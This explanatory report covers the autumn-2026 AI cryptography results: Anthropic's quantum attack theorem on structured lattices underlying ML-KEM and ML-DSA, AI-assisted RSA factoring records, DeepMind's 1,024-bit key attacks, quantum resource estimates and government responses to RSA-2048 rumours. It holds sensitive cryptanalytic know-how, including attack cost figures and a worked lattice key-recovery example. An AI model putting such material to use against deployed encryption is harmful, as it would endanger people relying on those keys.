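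## What Anthropic published: results on lattices, not RSA

Late on 30 November, Anthropic published the result that a group of cryptographers had known about for two weeks. It appeared in four papers on lattice cryptography that the company had produced with unreleased Claude models. The main paper proves that a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems far faster than earlier methods. The two main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems of that kind, but RSA does not.

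### Lattice problems and the standards built on them

A lattice is a regular pattern of dots. One can be drawn on squared paper from a starting point and two arrows, such as one that goes 3 squares right and 1 up, written (3, 1), and another that goes 1 left and 2 up, written (−1, 2). The dots are all the points that can be reached by adding and subtracting whole numbers of these arrows. Other pairs of arrows produce exactly the same dots, including (12, 11) and (7, 7), although these are long and point in almost the same direction.

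One way to look for the dot nearest the spot (4.8, 4.2) is to measure the spot in arrows and round to whole numbers. In the short arrows, it is 1.97 of the first plus 1.11 of the second. Rounding to 2 and 1 gives (5, 4), the nearest dot. In the long arrows, it is 0.6 of the first minus 0.34 of the second, and rounding to 1 and 0 gives (12, 11), a dot almost ten squares away. Someone who knows the short arrows can therefore remove a small error that rounding with the long ones would not. In the simplest lattice ciphers, the short arrows are the private key, the long arrows are the public key, and an encrypted message is a dot with a small error added.

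In two dimensions, the secret short arrows are easy to recover by hand. Subtracting (7, 7) from (12, 11) gives (5, 4), and subtracting that from (7, 7) gives (2, 3). Two more subtractions of the same kind give (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the short arrows. In several hundred dimensions there are far too many combinations to try.

ML-KEM uses the same task, written as equations. The public key contains a table of numbers $A$ and a list $b = As + e$, where $s$ is a secret list of small numbers and $e$ is a list of small errors. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 3,329. The possible values of $As$ form a lattice, and $b$ lies close to one of its points. Anyone who finds that point can work out $s$. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE.

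In generic LWE, every number in $A$ is random and independent of the others. ML-KEM's designers instead built $A$ from square blocks in which the first row determines the rest. Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. For example, if the first row is 5, 2, 7, 1, the next three are −1, 5, 2, 7; −7, −1, 5, 2; and −2, −7, −1, 5, so four numbers determine all sixteen entries. This pattern comes from a number system called a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The width of a block is the ring's degree, $n$, which is 256 in both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The number of blocks along each side of $A$ is the rank, $k$, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the three versions of ML-KEM. Lattices with this structure are called module lattices.

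The structure also makes keys much smaller. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a public key of 800 bytes, while the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses generic lattices, has one of 9,616 bytes. Until November, the structure had given attackers little practical help. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explained that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat these lattices as generic.

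### What the theorem covers

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives a compact statement of the main theorem. CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel whose new website had fed the rumor. For certain problems on module lattices of degree $n$ and rank $k$, including some versions of LWE, the algorithm needs about

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

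steps on a quantum computer, where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$ and the formula leaves out less important factors. If $k$ stays fixed, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so the running time is quasipolynomial.

If every unknown constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the formula gives $2^{64}$ steps for $n = 256$ and $2^{100}$ for $n = 1{,}024$. An exponential-time attack that also took $2^{64}$ steps at $n = 256$ would take $2^{256}$ at $n = 1{,}024$. Designers who relied on larger blocks to protect against quantum attacks would get much less protection than they expected.

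These figures illustrate growth and don't measure how many operations it would take to break a real key. CIRG estimated that number after using AI models to help optimize the attack. Even on assumptions that favor the attacker, breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, gave the minimum as a 302-digit number, which is $2^{1000}$ written out. NIST's target was for the smallest ML-KEM to be as hard to break as finding a 128-bit AES key, which takes about $2^{128}$ guesses. An attacker would do much better against real keys with the older methods, which are already hopeless.

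The speedup also depends on $n$ growing, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises $k$. Because $k$ is in the exponent of the formula, adding blocks quickly increases the computation the attack needs. FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has also been standardizing, uses larger blocks, with a degree of 512 or 1,024. Ryan counts it among the schemes whose key strengths cryptographers should reassess, though these degrees are also much smaller than the attack requires.

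Anthropic told CIRG's members that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice cipher with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on generic lattices. The other papers strengthen the theoretical case for generic lattices, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence in their favor. A separate line of work, which uses ordinary computers, applies OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to structured lattices, but the resulting attacks are only slightly faster than exponential.

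Anthropic published the proofs in Lean as well as in prose, so a computer has checked the theorem. This makes it better supported than the claims behind earlier lattice scares. The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* reported that Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft in August claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices. Three other researchers then proved a theorem that is an obstacle to his approach, and they knew of no good way around it.

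Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist critical of the trust people place in machine-checked proofs, pointed out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a Lean proof doesn't establish that the checked statement matches every published claim. He linked to a file named "departures" among Anthropic's documents. He added that a faster growth rate doesn't imply a usable attack. CIRG's estimate of more than $2^{1000}$ operations is not part of the theorem, so a cleverer implementation could lower it without contradicting the Lean proof.

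### Why current data is not in immediate danger

Aaronson gave three reasons on the day of the release. The attack needs a quantum computer. The constants in its running time are so large that it would be impractical even on a machine that could run Shor's algorithm. And people who use ML-KEM today generally don't use it alone.

A browser that supports ML-KEM typically runs two key exchanges at once, one with ML-KEM and one with elliptic curves, and combines the results into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both. This protects well against an attack on ML-KEM that runs on an ordinary computer, because the elliptic-curve exchange would still be secure. It protects much less against the attack Anthropic published, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run that attack could also break the elliptic-curve exchange with Shor's algorithm. Most of the reassurance about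 this attack comes from the fact that no such computer exists and that the attack would need an enormous amount of computation.

Cryptographers took an impractical result seriously because ML-KEM is already in wide use. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers support it, including Chrome and Safari, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH. ML-DSA is less common, because an attacker needs a quantum computer at the time of forging a signature but can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later. Ryan told people who already use the schemes to do nothing for now, since they were more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through the new attack.

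### A huge development or a "total nothing result"

Aaronson called the paper a "huge development in cryptanalysis". He thought structured LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and expected the field to fall back on generic lattices and accept larger keys. He remembered asking people in 2022, when NIST chose structured schemes, "why dance on the ledge?" He also warned that constants "can be and very often are improved".

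Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the lattice result "a total nothing result" that shouldn't be a big deal even in theoretical cryptography. He described the algorithm as "galactic", meaning it would need a computer with more bits than there are atoms in the universe. It also needs a quantum computer, which he said doesn't exist and may never exist. He pointed out that Shor published a far more efficient quantum attack on RSA 32 years ago, and people still use RSA.

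Both agree that nobody can carry out the attack. An MIT cryptographer said the necessary machine would be "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). Recht's estimate was much larger, while CIRG counted operations rather than size. They differ over whether quantum computers are worth preparing for. If Recht is right that they aren't, ML-KEM has little purpose and an attack on it hardly matters. But governments and browser makers adopted ML-KEM because they didn't want to rely on that prediction, so a new quantum attack on its mathematics is important news for them. Recht also understated the stakes by calling the target a "very particular proposed" scheme, since ML-KEM is a finished standard that millions of people use without knowing it.

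A practical attack would require an enormous improvement. Halving the exponent in CIRG's figure would still leave more than $2^{500}$ operations, and getting near $2^{128}$ would take at least three halvings. Exponents do fall, as they did in primality testing, but an eightfold drop is a lot to expect from routine work. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but left open whether they would reduce the work needed to break the actual standards.

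Anthropic's own assessment fell between the two. The company said it had tested the method against widely deployed schemes and found that it could not threaten them. In Otto's paraphrase, the company was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards' mathematics over the long run but still ranked them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reported that the company saw the results as a limited signal that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices. This seems about right, because the theorem shows that the structure can help an attacker, which was only suspected before, but there is no sign yet that it helps at the sizes people use.

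NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organizations to move to those standards faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said projections urgently need to be re-evaluated now that AI provides better tools for analysis. Two days earlier, Ryan had expected it to take weeks or months to work out the implications for the standards. NIST may have started early, since Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government on 16 November.

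CIRG advised moving to the new standards quickly, even though their mathematics has just come under attack, because delay would leave people relying on systems such as RSA that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Shor's algorithm needs roughly $2^{33}$ steps to break RSA-2048, ignoring constant factors, while the new attack on ML-KEM needs more than $2^{1000}$. CIRG also advised choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. NIST already has a backup, HQC, which doesn't use lattices, and CIRG urged it to standardize more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

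### What the models had done by July

Anthropic's earlier attacks on HAWK and a shortened AES help in judging how plausible the November rumors were. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST advanced to a third round in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that previous analysts had missed. According to CyberScoop, this halved HAWK's effective key strength, and its designers would have had to double the key size to restore it, making the scheme much less appealing.

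The AES result was further from practical use. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. The new attack worked on seven rounds and was 200 to 800 times faster, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). It also required the attacker to choose an impractical number of messages and see each one encrypted.

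Accounts differ on how much of this the model did on its own. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had largely conducted the research, while people supplied direction, computing power and extensive checking. Anthropic also wrote that one of its researchers had developed the HAWK attack "working with Mythos Preview". People spent weeks validating the findings.

In July, Anthropic described these two attacks as the strongest it had found so far. By mid-November, it had a theorem about the family of problems underlying two finalized standards. This history gave readers who knew it good reason to believe that an AI company might be holding an important cryptographic result. But a symmetry in a lattice and an attack on seven-round AES are not evidence of progress on factoring, a different problem with a much longer record of failed attempts.

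### What the briefings explain

On 16 November, Anthropic employees presented the lattice results at a conference at MIT, to an audience that Recht described as cryptography experts and "cryptocurrency swindlers". Several of CIRG's future members received the papers the same day. Recht thought the rumors started there. He could be right about the claim about lattices, which appeared on X on 20 November, but not about the claim about elliptic-curve signatures, which someone had already posted on 15 November.

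The papers also did not provide a new way to attack RSA. Their fast algorithm needs a quantum computer, and Shor's algorithm could already break RSA on a large enough one. Even if someone found a way to turn factoring into one of these lattice problems, a quasipolynomial method would be slower than Shor's. The rumor was about ordinary computers, for which Anthropic reported no improvement even against lattices.

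On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they were withholding were unrelated to the lattice papers. They added that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share those weaknesses. Before that, the papers had seemed to be the whole secret, and Recht wrote on 1 December that Anthropic had finally "released the actual result".

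## What has been published about factoring and RSA

Newsroom America listed some published results that lent the rumor credibility: Weis's factoring of a 270-digit number, Google DeepMind's two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Others also cited the papers that Google Research posted on 25 November. The factoring work falls short of what a 2,048-bit key would take by a factor of billions. The proofs in pure mathematics are much less closely connected to RSA than the headlines suggested.

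### The September records

The 270-digit number is RSA-896, one of the challenge numbers that the company RSA began publishing in 1991 so that people could measure how hard factoring is. As Cook (2026) pointed out in *New RSA number factored*, the names are confusing because some count decimal digits and others count bits. RSA-896 has 896 bits, while RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Another number, RSA-270, also has 270 digits but is one bit shorter than RSA-896. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-270 in November, so "the 270-digit number" in a later news story could mean either.

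In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gave the number and its two prime factors, each 135 digits long. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. A reader can check the last three digits by hand: the primes end in 919 and 489, $919 \times 489 = 449{,}391$, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

Weis used the number field sieve, as earlier record holders had. Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs, the chips AI companies use to train their models. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) reported that the GPUs were idle ones. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors the state of RSA, the job took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs.

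The record it beat was 16 days old. On 3 September Lu had posted a factor of RSA-260 on X and joked that he had found it with pencil and paper. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that a team at Cognition found it by running the number field sieve on GPUs, using the company's coding system Devin to build and operate the software. The work took about three weeks from the first prompt and about 4,900 GPU-days, which would cost roughly 400,000 dollars at market prices. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, wrote on 4 September that Lu seemed not to have used AI, and guessed that he had tried primes at random until one divided the number. That can't be right, since there are about $3 \times 10^{127}$ primes with 130 digits.

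Before September, the record had stood since February 2020, when six researchers factored RSA-250. The computation took about 2,700 core-years, meaning that one processor core would have needed about 2,700 years. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), sifting numbers took about 2,450 core-years and solving the system of equations took the other 250. The researchers spread the work across tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

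| Number | Length | Factored | Computing | Steps by the sieve formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | 900 core-years | $2^{77.7}$ |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | $2^{79.1}$ |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | $2^{80.5}$ |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | $2^{81.9}$ |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 bits | no | about 900 GPU-years (extrapolated) | $2^{86.8}$ |
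| RSA-2048 | 2,048 bits | no | about a trillion GPU-years (extrapolated) | $2^{116.9}$ |

The last column uses the formula for the sieve's running time without its correction term. The formula has matched the recent records fairly well. From RSA-240 to RSA-250, it predicts 2.7 times as much work, and the reported work tripled. From RSA-260 to RSA-896, it predicts 2.6 times as much, and the GPU time rose by a factor of 2.2, although the two records were set by different teams using different software.

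RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, a difference of 35 doublings. A million GPUs like the ones Weis used would need about a million years. At the price of the RSA-260 job, it would cost about 30 quadrillion dollars, more than 200 times the world's annual economic output. If the price of computing halved every two years, factoring RSA-2048 would cost what RSA-896 cost in September after about 70 years.

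Published estimates of this gap vary. Cook put RSA-2048 at roughly $10^{10}$ times the work of RSA-260, while the paper on TLS 1.3 put it at about $10^{11}$ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers. The estimates differ mostly because people calibrate the formula differently, and the difference would not help an attacker. *Is RSA broken?* says that the formula leaves out memory and the traffic between machines. Both become serious problems when the system of equations is very large, so factoring RSA-2048 is probably harder than the formula suggests.

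AI's contribution in September was to the engineering. By the formula, RSA-896 is 6.7 times as hard to factor as RSA-250, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the processor cores from 2020. Much of that improvement comes from the chips, and the rest comes from software that used them well, which specialists would have taken much longer to write without AI. The paper on TLS 1.3 estimates that AI shortened the calendar time by a factor of four to eight. Even after another 600-fold improvement, factoring RSA-2048 would take more than a billion GPU-years.

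Cryptographers use these records to decide how long keys should be, as Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, explained in SciTechDaily. The September results matter most for 1,024-bit keys. Factoring one would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. The computing would cost roughly $30 million, which a government or a large company could afford. Anyone still using such a key to protect something valuable had reason to replace it before the rumor started.

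### DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit keys

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that in November the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had further reduced the resources needed to forge signatures for these old 1,024-bit keys and found a less demanding way to factor them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

Both findings seem to be about the amount of calculation an attack requires, although the word "weaknesses" in Newsroom America's account could suggest a bug in a key generator or product. DeepMind's attacks threaten 1,024-bit keys but not 2,048-bit keys, as one would expect if they save steps in a calculation that grows quickly with the length of the key. By contrast, when a program chooses its primes badly, as CompleteFTP did, a longer key can be just as exposed as a short one.

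Factoring records don't measure every risk to RSA, because an attacker may be able to forge signatures without finding the primes. Forgery could therefore become easier even if the record stayed at 896 bits. Ferreira described September's attack on textbook RSA as within reach of a state but "not very practical yet".

The DeepMind results imply very little about the security of RSA-2048. If an improvement made factoring a thousand times cheaper at every key length, factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30,000, which a small criminal group could afford. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would still cost about $30 trillion, close to the annual economic output of the United States.

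### The Google Research papers

Google Research's six papers appeared on the same day as Aaronson's "bombshells" post. One is about factoring and another about discrete logarithms, a problem that other public-key systems rely on. BigGo Finance reported that some people on social media took them as evidence that AI had cracked RSA. Guillemet, of Ledger, read the factoring paper as a proof that the number field sieve is as fast as people already thought.

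The formula for the sieve assumes that the numbers it sifts break up into small primes about as often as random numbers of the same size. The factoring records support that assumption, but nobody had proved it. The proved bound from 1992 was about

$$\exp\left(\sqrt{\ln n \,\ln\ln n}\right),$$

which comes to $2^{146}$ steps for a 2,048-bit key. The bound that Google's Cogentic system proved has $\ln n$ to the power $1/3$, as in the formula for the sieve, where the old bound has the power $1/2$. For large enough numbers, the smaller power always wins.

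Guillemet did not consider this a break of RSA because standards bodies already base RSA key lengths on the sieve's estimated speed. Proving the estimate does not let an attacker do anything new or work any faster.

If anything, Guillemet's summary overstated the result's practical importance. The new bound has a constant of 105, which makes it far worse than the old one at any size people use. Ignoring correction terms, it is better only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits, and a single key of that length would fill more than seven terabytes.

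The discrete-logarithm paper has even less bearing on real systems. It deals with finite fields of small characteristic, number systems in which adding 1 to itself a few times gives 0. Researchers showed in 2014 that discrete logarithms in those fields can be computed in quasipolynomial time, and designers of practical ciphers have avoided them since. Another paper from November 2026, *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026), calls the number field sieve the fastest known practical method for factoring large numbers. On the evening of 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) still found no public confirmation that either AI lab had a polynomial-time factoring method.

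### Three famous theorems and no factoring method

The generalized Riemann hypothesis describes how evenly the primes are spread, which lets mathematicians estimate very accurately how many primes are below a given limit. But knowing that there are 25 primes below 100 doesn't help Eve find the two that multiply to 3233.

More generally, the proof could not suddenly make RSA keys easy to factor, because an attacker doesn't need a proof before running a program. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for more than a century. If some method factored quickly whenever the hypothesis was true, anyone could have tried it decades ago and checked the answer by multiplying. Something like this happened with primality testing. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test that was certain to be fast and correct if the generalized hypothesis held. The proof now guarantees that his test works but doesn't change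 the test. It can show that a 617-digit number isn't prime without revealing either of its factors.

VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. They differ only in sign, but for larger tables the determinant stays easy to compute while the permanent seems to become very hard. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no polynomial-size, formula-like recipe of additions and multiplications could compute the permanent. Aaronson explained that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ table takes at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ steps, and that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly smaller minimum.

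Those are lower bounds, which show that a task takes at least a certain amount of work. An attacker instead needs a method that takes less work than people expected. The new bounds are also far below the amount of work the best known methods take. If the unknown constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, Anthropic's bound for a table with 1,024 rows is about three million steps, while the best known method takes around $2^{1024}$. The theorem concerns the permanent, so even a much stronger version would not determine how hard it is to factor a number.

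OpenAI and Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better candidate, because it does provide faster methods. The hypothesis concerned puzzles in which a solver sets many switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. It held that the time needed to solve them must grow exponentially with the number of switches.

Anyone can turn factoring into a puzzle of this kind by writing out a multiplication and asking which inputs produce $n$, but the puzzle would be enormous. Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the schoolbook method involves about a million products of single bits, and the puzzle needs a switch for each. If the new methods divided the exponent by 20, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would still need about $2^{50{,}000}$ steps, compared with $2^{117}$ for the sieve. Factoring has had methods faster than exponential for decades,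 so the refutation gives the switch puzzles a smaller speedup than factoring already had.

The refutation affects how confident people should be about hard problems in general. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent because of it. A similarly small adjustment for factoring might be reasonable, but it would be a matter of judgment, since neither lab derived a factoring method from its result.

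### Why a proof of P ≠ NP would not protect RSA

In Aaronson's Thanksgiving sketch, the caller asks whether RSA would be secure if AI proved that P ≠ NP. Aaronson answers that P ≠ NP is necessary for secure cryptography based on hard problems, but not sufficient. He starts to explain the five possible worlds Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, but the caller cuts him off.

Impagliazzo's worlds differ in how useful hard problems are to people who want to keep secrets. In the first, P equals NP, or nearly so, and there are no hard problems of the right kind. In the second, hard problems exist but are so rare that nobody can produce one on purpose. In the third, people can easily produce hard problems, but not together with their solutions, so the owner of a cipher could no more solve them than an attacker could. In the fourth, secret-key ciphers work but public-key cryptography doesn't.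 In the fifth, Cryptomania, two strangers can agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Everyone who uses the web relies on ours being Cryptomania, and a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only the world in which P equals NP.

Even in Cryptomania, where secure public-key encryption is possible, RSA might not be secure, because most researchers doubt that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP.

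Another difficulty is that P and NP are about worst cases. A problem counts as hard if every method fails on some inputs, even if those inputs almost never come up. Half of all whole numbers are even, and anyone can find a factor of those at a glance. RSA is secure only if factoring is hard for nearly every product of two large random primes, because those are the numbers its users publish. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, found the same problem with a more ambitious idea, basing ciphers on problems that no computer can solve in general, such as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Turing's proof that no method works for every program doesn't show that any particular program is hard to predict. A cipher's designer would still have to show that the instances people use are hard, which nobody has done for RSA.

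### The argument that a fast method may still turn up

No one has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly, so the evidence for RSA's security is half a century of failed attempts to find a way. Zhang argues that cryptographers have to keep reassessing how much to trust this kind of evidence, because AI may discover mathematical techniques that people missed.

This is hard to dismiss after the autumn of 2026. Mathematicians had also worked for generations on the Riemann hypothesis and for more than forty years on VP versus VNP, and models settled both within four days. The many failed attempts at those problems turned out to be poor evidence that they would stay unsolved.

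Most of those successes were proofs, but breaking RSA would require a new algorithm. A closer precedent is a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all the points of a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it on 23 November and credited its main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, according to Aaronson. It runs in linear time without random choices, which researchers had been trying to achieve for decades. But the previous best method was slower by a factor of at most about 4 for any network a computer could store. A new factoring method would have to be billions of times faster than the sieve to matter for RSA-2048.

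The AI successes make it more likely that someone will soon find a fast factoring method, if one exists. They are much weaker evidence about whether one exists. The Riemann hypothesis had a great deal of evidence in its favor before the proof, and most experts expected VP and VNP to be different, so in those cases the models confirmed what people believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, however, was a widely used assumption about hardness that turned out to be false, so that result is the most worrying of the three for cryptographers.

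The published record is also a biased sample, because a company that found a practical way to factor 2,048-bit numbers would have every reason not to publish it. The lack of a paper is therefore weak evidence about what the labs know privately. Weis's record is slightly better evidence. He is an Anthropic engineer with access to Claude and many GPUs, yet in September he still used the number field sieve, which took 30 GPU-years to factor an 896-bit number. He apparently had nothing faster at the time. That doesn't rule out a discovery in October or November, or one that colleagues kept from him.

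### How large a quantum computer would have to be

A fast factoring method for quantum computers has existed since 1994, and researchers now try to reduce the size of the machine it needs. They count two kinds of quantum bits, or qubits. Physical qubits are the actual devices, which make frequent errors. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits, often hundreds, that together correct those errors. Researchers roughly estimate the running time by counting Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit only if two others are both 1. These are among the most resource-intensive steps in an error-corrected machine.

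An earlier design by Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå required about 6,200 logical qubits, or 20 million physical ones, and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates to factor a 2,048-bit number. Gidney's 2025 design requires fewer than one million physical qubits but a longer calculation. At one setting, it uses 1,435 logical qubits and 6.4 billion gates.

The latest estimate, dated 22 November 2026, reduces the calculation again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for better circuits and a separate program to check them, as described in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*. Their design needs 978 million gates and 2,433 logical qubits. That is more qubits than Gidney's 1,435, but the product of qubits and gates is 70 percent lower than his best. At 10,000 gates a second, a rate chosen only for comparison, his 6.4 billion gates would take more than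 a week and theirs would take about 27 hours.

A paper that came out three days before Aaronson's post used AI to reduce the number of gates needed to attack RSA-2048 by about a factor of six. A careless summary of it would have sounded just like the rumor. But the attack requires a quantum computer that nobody has built. The reduction would matter a great deal to someone who had one, but it doesn't help anyone with an ordinary computer.

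There is also little doubt that the method would work. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) proves that a complete quantum program, given a 2,048-bit product of two primes $p$ and $q$, returns one of them with a probability of at least 99 percent. The program takes 112 measured samples in seven batches. The theorem requires that $p-1$ and $q-1$ have no enormous common factor, a condition that random primes practically always meet. A companion theorem covers P-256, a common elliptic curve.

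Existing machines are nowhere near this. Cook wrote in September that quantum computers could not yet factor 21 without cheating. Experimenters have usually simplified the circuit by using what they already knew about the answer, which is impossible for a key whose factors are secret. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) mocked such demonstrations by matching the records with an old home computer, an abacus and a dog.

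The gap between existing hardware and a machine that could break RSA looks smaller when measured in qubits, but it is still large. IBM's Condor chip had 1,121 physical qubits in 2023. In 2025, physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in an array as qubits, but didn't run a calculation on them. Gidney's design needs up to a million qubits, which would have to work together for days while the machine corrected errors faster than new ones appeared.

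## What governments, the companies and unnamed sources have said

Between 30 November and 5 December, OpenAI, Anthropic and agencies in three countries commented on the record. Several of them had seen the withheld findings or been briefed by someone who had, unlike the people who had passed on the rumor. They confirmed that a discovery exists, but none announced a break of RSA.

### Germany's review

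The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told Reuters on 30 November that its cryptography experts were "reviewing the matter intensively", referring to the claim that somebody had broken RSA-2048. The Straits Times published the story, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), hours before Anthropic released the lattice papers, so the BSI was reacting to the rumor rather than a publication.

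The BSI neither confirmed nor denied the claim, and it refused to give any further assessment until its experts had finished their work. It didn't say what they were examining. There was no public paper, method or factored key, and no AI company had publicly claimed a break. The experts could reread the published work on factoring, or ask the companies and allied agencies what they knew, but nobody had shown them an attack to test.

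The BSI advises banks and ministries on encryption, so it would look into a rumor this large even if its experts thought it was almost certainly false. Checking takes a few people a few days, and missing a real break would be a disaster. The review is therefore good evidence that people in government had heard the rumor, but almost none that it was true. No result has become public, which doesn't support either side, because the BSI may still be working, may have found nothing to assess, or may have learned something from an ally that it can't repeat.

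### Two American texts on one day

On 2 December, the US government confirmed that AI companies had found something. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the country's classified networks, issued a press release for the people who run those networks. It also issued a joint statement that day with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office.

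The agencies write "SI" where nearly everyone else writes "AI". Their joint statement, which the NSA posted on its website, spells it out as "Super Intelligence". They use the term for the whole AI industry and its products, so their "SI companies" are firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST used the same abbreviation a day later. Geller (2026) replaced it with "[AI]" when quoting the agencies in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. A reader unaware of this usage could easily think the government was announcing that a machine far cleverer than any human had defeated encryption.

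The NSA's release and the joint statement describe the discovery in nearly identical words. The NSA (2026) wrote that the companies' findings affect the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and the joint statement refers to "some cryptography currently in use". Either phrase could describe an attack that reads anyone's messages in a minute or a theorem that takes a few bits off a safety margin nobody was close to exhausting. "Currently in use" rules out schemes that are still only candidates, as HAWK was, but it fits RSA and many other systems.

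The texts differ on how serious the danger is. According to the NSA's release, the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" present "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to the joint statement, recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The NSA put its name to both texts on the same day.

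The two statements are compatible. The NSA was describing the combined danger from the new discoveries and quantum computers, which can be significant even if the discoveries add little to it, while the joint statement is about the advances in AI alone. Also, "significant" describes how much harm a threat could do, whereas "immediate" and "widespread" describe how soon it would arrive and how many people it would reach. If a foreign intelligence service recorded an embassy's encrypted traffic now and decrypted it in 2034, the damage could be severe, but it would not happen this year and would affect hardly anyone outside the embassy.

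The NSA was writing for people with that problem. It reminded them that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later, and that the algorithms built into some hardware may be hard to change while the device is in service. A weakness that might become usable in ten years calls for work now on a network that carries information meant to stay secret for decades, but not from someone buying shoes online.

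Read strictly, the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still be true if a few high-value targets were in danger today, or if everyone would be in danger several years from now. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the drafters chose "and" deliberately. The agencies called their judgment a "current assessment" made "in consultation with these technology companies", so it depends partly on what the companies told them and may change.

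Some of the coverage overstated the warning. Geller's opening sentence said that, in the government's view, AI models are getting closer to cracking the encryption behind all of modern life. The agencies had written that the models' ability to solve mathematical problems has "real implications" for digital security. Geller's article also reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

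### What the NSA's advice implies about RSA

The NSA also published technical guidance with its release, and people soon searched it for clues. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use. But the NSA did not describe those methods as broken or weakened, and it had not approved any of them for national security systems. A method's appearance on the list is therefore poor evidence that an AI company has found a flaw in it.

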